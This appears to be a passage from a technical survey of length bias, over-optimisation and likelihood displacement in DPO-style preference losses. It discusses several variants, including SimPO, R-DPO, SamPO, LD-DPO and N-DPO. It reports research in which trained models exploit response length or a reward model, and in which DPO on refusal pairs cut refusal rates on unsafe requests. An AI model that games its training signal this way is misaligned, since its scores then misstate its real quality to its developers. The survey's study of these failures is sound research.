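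A bias of 5% to 8% in the data seems too small to explain a doubling, so Park and colleagues examined DPO's implicit reward. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on answers that the trained model had written. They conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as reinforcement learning exploits a reward model on text outside the reward model's training data.

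However, part of this correlation follows from the definition of the reward. When a model samples its own text, the expected log-ratio of each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative. The summed reward of the model's own answers therefore tends to grow with length even if training taught it nothing about length. This need not hold for responses from a dataset. The doubling in length is solid evidence of a problem, but the reward analysis is weaker evidence about its cause.

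### SimPO with and without averaging

Meng and colleagues tested averaging by removing it from SimPO, which leaves a loss on summed log-probabilities with a margin and no reference model. The table gives win rates in percent. Lengths are in characters for AlpacaEval 2 and in tokens for Arena-Hard.

| | Mistral base, averaged | Mistral base, summed | Mistral instruct, averaged | Mistral instruct, summed |
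|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 21.5 | 11.9 | 32.1 | 19.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 20.8 | 13.2 | 34.8 | 19.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 16.6 | 9.4 | 21.0 | 16.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length | 1,868 | 2,345 | 2,193 | 2,067 |
| Arena-Hard, length | 699 | 851 | 539 | 679 |

Without averaging over tokens, every win rate fell, and answers became 22% to 26% longer in three of the four comparisons. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the output. Verbosity alone can't explain the drop in the fourth comparison, where the instruct model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 became 6% shorter but its length-controlled win rate still fell by 13 points.

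On held-out responses, the Spearman correlation between a response's length and its average log-likelihood per token was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. A correlation of 1 would mean that the longer of two responses always has the higher probability per token. The fine-tuned model from which training started had a correlation similar to SimPO's, so SimPO left the relationship roughly as it was, while the two losses that sum over tokens strengthened it.

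In another test, the model trained with averaging gave the chosen response the higher reward on average, whatever the difference in length. The model trained without averaging gave the rejected response the higher reward when the chosen one was shorter. However, the researchers scored both models with the averaged reward, which only the first was trained on.

These tests measure how models score existing text, not how much they write. Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, despite the stronger correlation, DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter. Their detailed results show a larger difference than the footnote suggests.

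| Setting | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Change | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 1,477 | 1,868 | +26% | 628 | 699 | +11% |
| Mistral instruct | 1,808 | 2,193 | +21% | 518 | 539 | +4% |
| Llama 3 base | 1,585 | 1,795 | +13% | 563 | 704 | +25% |
| Llama 3 instruct | 1,883 | 1,825 | −3% | 528 | 504 | −5% |

Models trained with SimPO gave longer answers than those trained with DPO in three of the four settings. After Meng and colleagues relabelled the Llama 3 instruct data with a stronger reward model, the SimPO model's answers were 11% shorter than the DPO model's (1,777 characters against 2,000).

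As further evidence that SimPO hardly exploits length, the SimPO paper says the method's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. But for Mistral instruct, the length-controlled rate is 32.1% and the raw rate is 34.8%. DPO's length-controlled rate is higher than its raw rate in all four settings, so the comparison does not distinguish the two losses.

CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) is a more informative comparison. It uses summed log-probabilities without a reference model and adds a supervised loss on the chosen response. Its AlpacaEval 2 answers were about 27% longer than SimPO's on average across the four settings, and 48% longer on Mistral instruct. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens seems to prevent much of the lengthening that comes with dropping the reference model, but SimPO's answers were still no shorter than those of DPO, which keeps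 the reference model.

### An ablation with a different result

Wu and colleagues, who developed AlphaDPO, ran SimPO without dividing by token count, and it stayed competitive. The table compares AlpacaEval 2 win rates for their SimPO runs with and without the division.

| Starting model | Length-controlled, averaged | Length-controlled, summed | Raw, averaged | Raw, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
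| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 43.8 | 42.4 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, relabelled data | 55.6 | 49.2 | 49.6 | 52.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 30.2 | 30.5 | 32.1 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 72.4 | 71.2 | 65.0 | 69.9 |

Removing the average raised the raw win rate in all four settings, by 2.4 to 6.1 points. The length-controlled rate fell clearly in only one of them. Longer answers of similar or slightly lower quality would produce this pattern, but Wu and colleagues don't report answer lengths. Small differences may also be noise, since they report DPO's raw win rate on the relabelled data as 50.8% in one table and 53.3% in another.

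The Mistral result is the most puzzling. Both groups started from the same version of Mistral 7B Instruct and used the pairs that Meng and colleagues had released, but removing the average lowered one group's score by 13 points and did not lower the other's.

A likely reason is the coefficient $\beta$. Suppose every token has a log-probability of −1, and the chosen response is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. With summed log-probabilities and $\beta = 2.5$, a typical value for SimPO, the reward difference is −250 and the pair has full weight in the gradient. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the difference is +250 and the pair has almost no weight. Training would then use almost only the pairs in which the longer response was the chosen one. With $\beta = 0.01$ and no margin, the differences shrink to −1 and +1, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so both kinds of pair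 contribute.

The two results would be compatible if Meng and colleagues kept SimPO's usual $\beta$ when they removed the average, and Wu and colleagues rescaled it. This is a guess, because neither group lists the coefficient for these runs, but the drop from 32.1% to 19.1% may be partly due to a badly scaled $\beta$.

### Adding the average to DPO

Removing averaging from SimPO also exposes the loss to the large initial length gap that a reference model would cancel, so adding averaging to DPO is a cleaner test. When Meng and colleagues did this in their two Mistral settings, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% in the base setting and fell from 26.8% to 21.7% in the instruct setting.

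They attribute the difference to the data. In the base setting the pairs have a strong length bias, while in the instruct setting the chosen and rejected responses have similar lengths. That explains why averaging didn't help the instruct model, but not why it made it worse. When the two responses in a pair have the same length, averaging only rescales $\beta$ for that pair, so the five-point drop may come from the choice of $\beta$ or from long pairs having less influence.

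Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO over a much wider range of settings. They first fine-tuned Phi-3 Medium, then trained it on a filtered part of SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness. They evaluated it on prompts from a different source, the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless data, and used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the gold scorer.

They tried five values of $\beta$ for DPO, from 0.01 to 0.5, and six for LN-DPO, from 1.0 to 3.5. For SimPO they combined four values of $\beta$, from 1.0 to 2.5, with six margins, from 0.5 to 1.6. They ran each combination for one and for three epochs and at several learning rates, and widened the ranges until the results levelled off or became erratic. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU hours. The table compares the best run of each method and gives changes as a percentage of DPO's value.

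| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gold score | 1.6 | +0.3% | +2.7% |
| Mean length | 119.8 tokens | −15.9% | −22.9% |
| Wins against the dataset's chosen response | 77.1% | +0.8% | +3.1% |
| Wins against the fine-tuned model | 60.7% | +2.1% | +5.0% |

LN-DPO's answers averaged about 101 tokens and SimPO's about 92, with no loss in measured quality. LN-DPO's best model beat DPO's on 49.5% of prompts and lost on 49.0%. SimPO's best model beat DPO's on 51.1% and lost on 47.5%.

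The effect on length was weaker away from the best settings. Among the top 25% of each method's runs, LN-DPO produced more very long responses than DPO, although SimPO's were still the shortest overall. Ahrabian and colleagues mention that many DPO runs failed to improve on the fine-tuned model. Those runs may have stayed close to that model's response length, which would make DPO look more concise than it is when training succeeds.

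Length normalisation improved quality more consistently than it shortened responses. Over the whole grid, LN-DPO and SimPO had higher average scores than DPO, whose performance dropped sharply from its best run to its 75th-percentile run. A developer who can do only a few runs can therefore be more confident that length normalisation will improve the score than that it will shorten answers.

The experiment tried 24 combinations of $\beta$ and margin for SimPO but only five or six values of $\beta$ for the other losses, so SimPO had more chances to produce an unusually good run. Generation stopped at 256 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how long the longest answers would have become. It also used only one model and one training set, so its result doesn't overturn Meng and colleagues' finding that SimPO produced longer answers. In the experiment by Grinsztajn and colleagues, too, averaging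 shortened summaries only early in training.

### R-DPO's length penalty

Other methods act on length more directly. Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ for every token from the reward in the RLHF objective, then repeat DPO's derivation. The reward becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

and the loss, which later papers call R-DPO (regularised DPO), is

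$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The plus sign is correct, although it can seem to reward longer chosen responses. It lowers the loss on pairs in which the chosen response is longer, so those pairs need less training. The table of losses in the AlphaDPO paper has a minus sign, which would have the opposite effect.

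In the earlier example, the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and their rewards under DPO are 2 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.01$, R-DPO's penalty adds 3 to the reward difference, which lowers the pair's gradient weight from 0.27 to 0.018. If the labels were reversed, the weight would rise from 0.73 to 0.98. R-DPO therefore changes how much each pair counts, but unlike averaging, it still gives every token within a pair the same weight, so the longer response keeps its larger share of the update.

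In Park and colleagues' experiments, the penalty kept answers much closer in length to those of the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 judged the answers against the chosen responses in the dataset. At a given $\beta$, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogues and slightly lowered it on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, an unchanged win rate at a shorter length is a good result.

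Raising $\beta$ can also shorten DPO's answers, but it also restricts what else the model can learn. Models trained with the length penalty and a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those from DPO with $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. They also moved further from the reference model, so length is not simply a by-product of KL divergence.

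On dialogues with $\beta = 0.1$, DPO almost doubled the length of the fine-tuned model's answers within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked then. The run with the penalty kept improving for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate than DPO. Its answers were a little over half as long as DPO's, and its KL divergence was less than 40% of DPO's.

Results on larger models are less impressive. In the four settings Meng and colleagues tested, R-DPO's AlpacaEval 2 answers were only 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's. R-DPO's length-controlled win rate was 2.3 points higher than DPO's on Mistral base and within a point of it elsewhere. One difficulty is that a value of $\alpha$ that suits one dataset may be useless on another, because the penalty depends on the length difference in tokens. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a difference of 3 tokens between two summaries shifts the value inside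 the sigmoid by 0.15, while a difference of 200 tokens between two chat responses shifts it by 10 and overwhelms the rewards.

### SamPO's equal samples

SamPO instead samples tokens from the longer response so that both responses contribute the same number. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* tests the idea on two subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 27,000 pairs, one in which the chosen response is always longer and one in which it is always shorter. The table shows Tulu 2 13B's average score, in percent, on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

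| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

After training on pairs in which the chosen response was always shorter, DPO's IFEval score fell from 37.2% to 6.0%, while SamPO's fell to 33.9%. This is probably because the longer rejected response dominates DPO's update, whereas SamPO gives both responses an equal share. The two methods did about equally well on pairs with longer chosen responses, which suggests that SamPO's correction matters most when the labels favour shorter responses.

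The developers also compared response lengths on AlpacaEval 2 after training on all of UltraFeedback. They call R-DPO "length-normed DPO", although it does not average over tokens. The table shows lengths in tokens and length-controlled win rates.

| Method | Tulu 2 13B, length | Tulu 2 13B, win rate | Llama 3 8B Instruct, length | Llama 3 8B Instruct, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 262 | 10.0 | 421 | 22.9 |
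| DPO | 372 | 15.0 | 422 | 23.2 |
| R-DPO | 250 | 13.4 | 377 | 27.4 |
| SimPO | 336 | 7.8 | 375 | 31.3 |
| DPO-SANorm | 283 | 14.5 | – | – |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6 | 375 | 32.0 |

DPO lengthened Tulu 2's answers by 42% but didn't change the length of Llama 3's. The SamPO developers suggest that Llama 3's extensive earlier training made its answer length more stable. On Tulu 2, R-DPO and the averaging variant DPO-SANorm both wrote shorter answers than SamPO but had lower win rates, even after correcting for length.

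In a separate human evaluation, annotators judged answers from a model based on Qwen1.5-72B in reading comprehension, logical reasoning and role play. They found 78.2% of the answers acceptable after SamPO training and 72.0% after DPO training. The developers don't report answer lengths for this test, so it is stronger evidence that SamPO improves quality than that it reduces verbosity.

### LD-DPO's discount

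LD-DPO (length-desensitised DPO) keeps all the tokens but discounts those that the longer response has in excess. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* defines the common length $\ell_p$ as the length of the shorter response and replaces each response's log-probability with

$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\ell_p}\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) + \alpha\sum_{i=\ell_p+1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

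Here $\alpha$ is a factor between 0 and 1, unrelated to R-DPO's penalty. When $\alpha = 1$ the loss is DPO, and when $\alpha = 0$ it depends only on the first $\ell_p$ tokens. Values in between keep some of the influence of length, since the extra content may be what makes a longer answer better.

For the pair with 400 and 100 tokens, suppose the chosen response's log-ratio is 0.05 at every token and the reference model's probabilities get the same discount. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the chosen response's total falls from 20 to 12.5, against 10 for the rejected one. With $\alpha = 0$, it falls to 5, which is also SamPO's expected total. The two responses have equal totals at $\alpha = 1/3$, and below that the rejected response has the higher total.

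SamPO is equally likely to drop any token of the longer response, while LD-DPO always discounts the end. The end includes the token that stops generation, so a small $\alpha$ trains the model only weakly on where to finish a long response. If the answer to a question comes in the last paragraph, LD-DPO also discounts the most important part of the response.

The developers trained base and instruct versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on UltraFeedback. They report that answers were 10% to 40% shorter than DPO's and that results on chat and reasoning benchmarks were better. They also found that more capable models were less sensitive to length during DPO, which fits the stable length of Llama 3's responses in the SamPO experiments.

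The LD-DPO developers searched $\alpha$ in steps of 0.1, but list only one setting for each competing method: $\beta = 2.0$ and $\gamma = 1.0$ for SimPO, and a penalty of 0.05 per token for R-DPO. The reduction in length relative to DPO follows fairly directly from the discount. LD-DPO's lead over SimPO and R-DPO is less certain, because those methods may have needed other settings for some of the six models.

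### Answers that become too short

Averaging can also coincide with the opposite failure. The SamPO developers trained Pythia 2.8B on the two datasets Park and colleagues had used, then used GPT-4 to compare 256 answers with the fine-tuned model's.

| Method | Dialogues, win rate (%) | Dialogues, tokens | Summaries, win rate (%) | Summaries, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5 | 250 | 61.0 | 54 |
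| R-DPO | 69.0 | 246 | 58.1 | 47 |
| SimPO | 78.9 | 15 | 33.3 | 32 |
| SamPO | 82.8 | 113 | 65.7 | 70 |

SimPO's dialogue answers averaged 15 tokens, less than a fifth of the average chosen response. In one example, the preferred response offers to send some links, while SimPO's entire answer is "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the fine-tuned model's in 79% of cases, so the problem was not visible in the win rate. The short summaries did badly, and some lacked a subject or were ungrammatical.

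The experiment doesn't isolate averaging as the cause, because SimPO also lacks a reference model that could keep it near its starting behaviour, and the comparison doesn't include LN-DPO. The token weights don't predict such a collapse either, since the chosen dialogue responses are slightly longer than the rejected ones on average. The result does show that a loss can remove the advantage of long answers without making the model's answers a sensible length.

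R-DPO's dialogue length matches another method's in the same table to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error. It also conflicts with the much shorter answers that Park and colleagues obtained. SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, so sampling equal numbers of tokens from both responses doesn't always reduce length either.

### Long reasoning outputs

The problem is larger for models that reason at length before answering, because one response can run to thousands of tokens. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop such models from abandoning a promising line of reasoning. They found the points where a model changed direction, forced it to continue with its current approach instead, and used the continuations that reached the correct answer as the chosen responses. The rejected responses were what the model had originally written, which was usually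 much longer.

They trained on these pairs in two ways, using either whole reasoning traces or only the continuations after the change of direction. Their method, STPO, applies SimPO's loss to the continuations. The table gives the average number of tokens on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2024.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B, AIME |
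|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,385 | 11,273 | 4,724 | 10,895 |
| DPO, whole traces | 4,273 | 10,701 | 4,495 | 10,812 |
| SimPO, whole traces | 4,049 | 10,592 | 2,908 | 9,151 |
| DPO, continuations | 4,428 | 11,364 | 4,594 | 10,628 |
| STPO, continuations | 2,691 | 7,577 | 2,139 | 7,640 |

On the continuations, STPO cut length by 30% to 55%, while DPO changed it by less than 3% in either direction. STPO also raised accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points on both sets of problems for both models. Supervised fine-tuning on the same short continuations reduced length by a similar amount on the smaller model, so the chosen responses contained the information needed to write less, though DPO made little use of it. However, fine-tuning also lowered that model's accuracy from 82.0% to 78.0% on MATH-500 and from 27.5% to 20.8% on AIME.

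Peng and colleagues attribute this to DPO's sensitivity to length differences, and the arithmetic of a summed reward supports them. Suppose the rejected response has 4,000 tokens and $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering each token's log-probability by 0.01 gives the response a reward of −4, and the pair's gradient weight drops from 0.5 to 0.018 before the chosen response has changed. An averaged reward with $\beta = 2.5$ would have moved by only 0.025, so training would continue to raise the short response's probability. Averaging also gives extra weight to the shorter response's end marker, which favours brevity here because the shorter response is the chosen one.

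This is the clearest case of a length-normalised loss shortening a model's output, and the data here favour short responses. STPO also has a margin and no reference model, so the comparison doesn't show that averaging causes the whole effect. A much smaller $\beta$ might keep DPO from losing its gradient so early, and training LN-DPO on the same continuations would show whether the reference model makes a difference.

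## Over-optimisation and falling likelihoods

Over-optimisation shows in the quality of the text a model writes. For example, its answers may get longer but no better. Likelihood displacement is a separate failure, in which the probabilities the model gives to the chosen and rejected responses fall. The two don't always occur together. In some of Vu and colleagues' speech experiments, quality fell without displacement.

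### Quality and distance from the reference model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured how quality changes as a policy drifts from its reference model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. They set seven KL budgets for each loss by varying $\beta$. At four intermediate checkpoints and after one epoch, they used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

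For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with loose budgets did best after a quarter of an epoch, then got worse while their divergence kept increasing. The 1B model diverged most and started to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model declined less, and with IPO it declined little or not at all. IPO also reached lower divergences than the other two losses at the same $\beta$, as expected from its fixed target for the reward gap.

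Gao and colleagues had fitted similar curves for policies trained against a separate reward model. They found one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The reinforcement learning formula also fits the direct losses, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

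Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants, and the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$. Its error is half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fits about as well. The data are therefore stronger evidence that the curve rises and then falls than that it follows this particular formula.

The decline doesn't show in the usual training statistics. With DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly was closely related to the win rate. With IPO, that share seemed weakly related to the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both measures.

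Rafailov and colleagues also trained the 2.8B model with Park and colleagues' length penalty. The penalty changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not remove the hump, and may have made it worse. The penalised model reached higher length-corrected win rates than ordinary DPO, but did worse when it stayed close to the reference model. So length is not the only thing a model can exploit. This experiment did not test averaging over tokens. The nearest evidence on that comes from Grinsztajn and colleagues, who found that models trained with averaged losses also ended up exploiting the reward model.

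### Why the loss leaves room for this

Direct losses have no separate reward model to exploit, so the decline needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a preference dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible responses and that the loss leaves the rest almost unconstrained. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible responses. The dataset contains the first two in both orders, $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$ and $y_2$ preferred to $y_1$, and omits $y_3$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) meets this condition, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on $y_3$ and splits the rest equally.

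A simulation showed the same behaviour with consistent labels. A small recurrent network chose one of three actions at each step, and its dataset contained one preference between two action sequences. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred sequence, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the dataset and made both sequences in the pair less probable.

Averaging over tokens doesn't close this gap. Let $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ be the summed log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. For any constant $c$, these changes leave the losses exactly as they were:

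$$\text{DPO: } (\ell_w - c,\; \ell_l - c) \qquad\qquad \text{LN-DPO: } \big(\ell_w - c\,|y_w|,\; \ell_l - c\,|y_l|\big)$$

If a chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100, DPO's loss stays the same when both log-ratios fall by 50. LN-DPO's loss stays the same when they fall by 200 and 50 respectively, which is 0.5 per token for each. Dividing by token count changes how far each log-ratio can fall without affecting the loss, but both can still fall. The same falls in log-probability leave SimPO's loss unchanged, since the reference model in LN-DPO only adds a constant for each pair.

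### Where the lost probability goes

When the chosen response becomes less probable, other responses must become more probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" first reduces the problem to one prompt and single-token answers. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B were trained with DPO to prefer one word to another. The preferred word's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. When OLMo learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Because each run used one prompt and single-token answers, the results rule out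 some earlier explanations, such as conflicts between training examples or between the tokens of a long response.

In their theory, the effect comes from how a model represents words. A language model computes an internal vector for the text so far and compares it with a stored vector for each token. Training on a pair moves the internal vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose each word's vector is a single number, +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector by −1 − (−1.5) = +0.5. Apart from a constant shared by all words, the log-probabilities then change in proportion to +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both.

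For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let $\mathbf{e}_w$ and $\mathbf{e}_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the two responses. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{e}_l - \|\mathbf{e}_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by score and trained models on groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall. In the lowest-scoring groups, the chosen responses became more probable. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the fall.

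The CHES score depends on length because nearly any two internal vectors point in broadly similar directions. In the extreme case where every token has the same unit vector, the score equals $|y_w|\,(|y_l| - |y_w|)$. That is −120,000 for a chosen response of 400 tokens and a rejected one of 100, and +30,000 with the labels reversed. DPO should therefore lower the likelihood of chosen responses most when the rejected ones are longer.

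Giving tokens LN-DPO's weights in the same simplified formula changes the score to

$$\frac{\mathbf{e}_w\cdot\mathbf{e}_l}{|y_l|} - \frac{\|\mathbf{e}_w\|^2}{|y_w|}$$

When the vectors are identical, this is zero for any pair of lengths. By this reasoning, averaging removes the part of displacement caused by a longer rejected response, but not the part caused by similar content. Averaging also removes the protection that a longer chosen response gives under DPO.

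### Training on refusals that reduces refusals

Similarity between the preferred and rejected responses matters in safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse more of them. They sampled two responses from each model to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. They used a judge model to label refusals, and preferred these to responses that complied. The ranking model PairRM broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

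After DPO on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could have reduced refusals. As with "No" and "Never", DPO contrasted two answers with nearly the same meaning and shifted probability to answers with the opposite meaning.

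When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also raised them, but by less. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers still tended to have the highest length-normalised scores, so dividing by length does not make such pairs safe to train on. The experiment did not include LN-DPO or SimPO.

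Displacement is less alarming in ordinary chat training, where Razin and colleagues think it may often be benign. Rafailov and colleagues even argue that some of it is unavoidable. If the reference model has learned to imitate the chosen responses, those responses resemble samples from it, and so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\right] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

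A KL divergence is never negative, so the average log-ratio of the chosen responses must fall as the policy moves away from the reference model in any direction. In the Reddit experiments, the win rate rose at first as this average fell, and dropped only later. A moderate fall in the chosen responses' probability therefore does not prove that training has damaged the policy.

### Keeping the pair's total probability constant

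Im and colleagues try to limit displacement by "normalising" rewards, which here means requiring the probabilities of all possible responses to add up to one, not dividing by token count. This requirement disappears from DPO's loss when $Z(x)$ cancels.

In one example, the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the dataset contains one pair, with B preferred to A. The example treats the probabilities as unnormalised scores, so DPO can lower the scores of both A and B while C's stays at 0.3. If A falls to 0.2 and B to 0.25, the three scores add up to 0.75, and C's share of the total rises to 0.4 even though C is not in the preference pair. If A instead falls to 0.25 and B rises to 0.45, their combined score is still 0.7 and C's share doesn't change. A real language model's probabilities always add up to one, so C would gain everything that A and B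 lose.

No developer can list every response, so Im and colleagues conserve the total of the two in the pair. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the geometric means of the two responses' token probabilities, their penalty is

$$\mathcal{R} = \lambda\left(\log\frac{p_w + p_l}{p_w^{\mathrm{ref}} + p_l^{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^2$$

Adding the penalty to LN-DPO gives N-DPO, and adding it to SimPO gives N-SimPO. If both means start at 0.5, moving them to 0.6 and 0.4 incurs no penalty. Moving them to 0.4 and 0.3 incurs a penalty of $0.127\lambda$, or about 0.013 with $\lambda = 0.1$, the largest value in the search.

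Because the penalty uses per-token means, it keeps a per-token level steady and does not conserve probability in the literal sense of the example. If the means for two 100-token responses move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4, the pair's total probability rises by a factor of about 40 million. That total starts out so small that the rest of the distribution hardly changes.

#### A few tokens carry much of the fall

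Im and colleagues then looked at the change in each token's log-probability. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct after DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction. But the largest fall in each response was typically about 10, which divides that token's probability by about 22,000.

In their figures for Mistral 7B Instruct, 4.9% of 58,655 tokens counted as outliers after DPO. These tokens changed by −4.09 on average, compared with −0.30 over all tokens, so they account for about two thirds of the net fall. The most frequent outliers were punctuation marks, line breaks and words such as "the". A whole response can thus become much less probable while the probabilities of most of its tokens barely change, which helps explain why generated text can improve even as chosen responses become less probable.

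On Llama, N-DPO moved the extreme tokens much closer to zero and left the rest of the distribution nearly unchanged. On Mistral, N-DPO produced larger changes than DPO. The average change was −0.48 after N-DPO and −0.30 after DPO, and the most extreme token fell by 40 instead of 23. The learning rate selected for N-DPO on Mistral was three times DPO's, which may account for the larger changes.

The penalty acts more strongly on improbable tokens, but Im and colleagues overstate the difference. They argue that it acts mainly on these tokens because each token's gradient is divided by its probability. In a softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability. This gradient is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and close to 1 for an almost impossible token, so the improbable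 token gets about ten times the weight rather than millions of times.

#### Results for N-DPO and N-SimPO

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, and the average change on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning, in percentage points. All models were trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Mistral 7B, win rate | Mistral 7B, tests | Llama 3.1 8B, win rate | Llama 3.1 8B, tests | OLMo 7B, win rate | OLMo 7B, tests |
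|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.17 | – | 18.84 | – | 4.50 | – |
| DPO | 23.66 | −2.80 | 21.72 | −3.25 | 8.96 | −1.58 |
| N-DPO | 25.48 | −0.98 | 24.97 | +3.04 | 9.88 | +0.72 |
| SimPO | 26.34 | −3.27 | 26.74 | +1.14 | 5.15 | −0.73 |
| N-SimPO | 26.05 | −3.41 | 25.54 | +3.69 | 8.70 | −4.81 |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 20.11 | +3.88 | 4.12 | +0.53 | 2.69 | −4.89 |

N-DPO beat DPO on both measures for all three models. On Llama, N-SimPO improved test results but lowered the win rate. On OLMo it did the opposite, and on Mistral it made little difference.

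N-DPO adds both averaging and the penalty to DPO. Adding the penalty to LN-DPO raised win rate by 1.9 points on Mistral, 0.9 on Llama and 0.7 on OLMo. These gains are consistent but uncertain, because N-DPO's scores in this comparison differ from those in the table above by 1.9 to 4.4 points.

### SimPO as entropy-regularised training

The over-optimisation experiments above all kept a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, ask what happens without one. They start from a reinforcement learning objective that rewards entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, instead of closeness to a reference model:

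$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \tau\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

From here, the steps of DPO's derivation give a loss on summed log-probabilities, with $\tau$ in place of $\beta$ and no reference model. Dividing the sums by length and subtracting a margin turns this loss into SimPO. Çağatan and Akgün stress that these two steps are practical additions and do not follow from the derivation.

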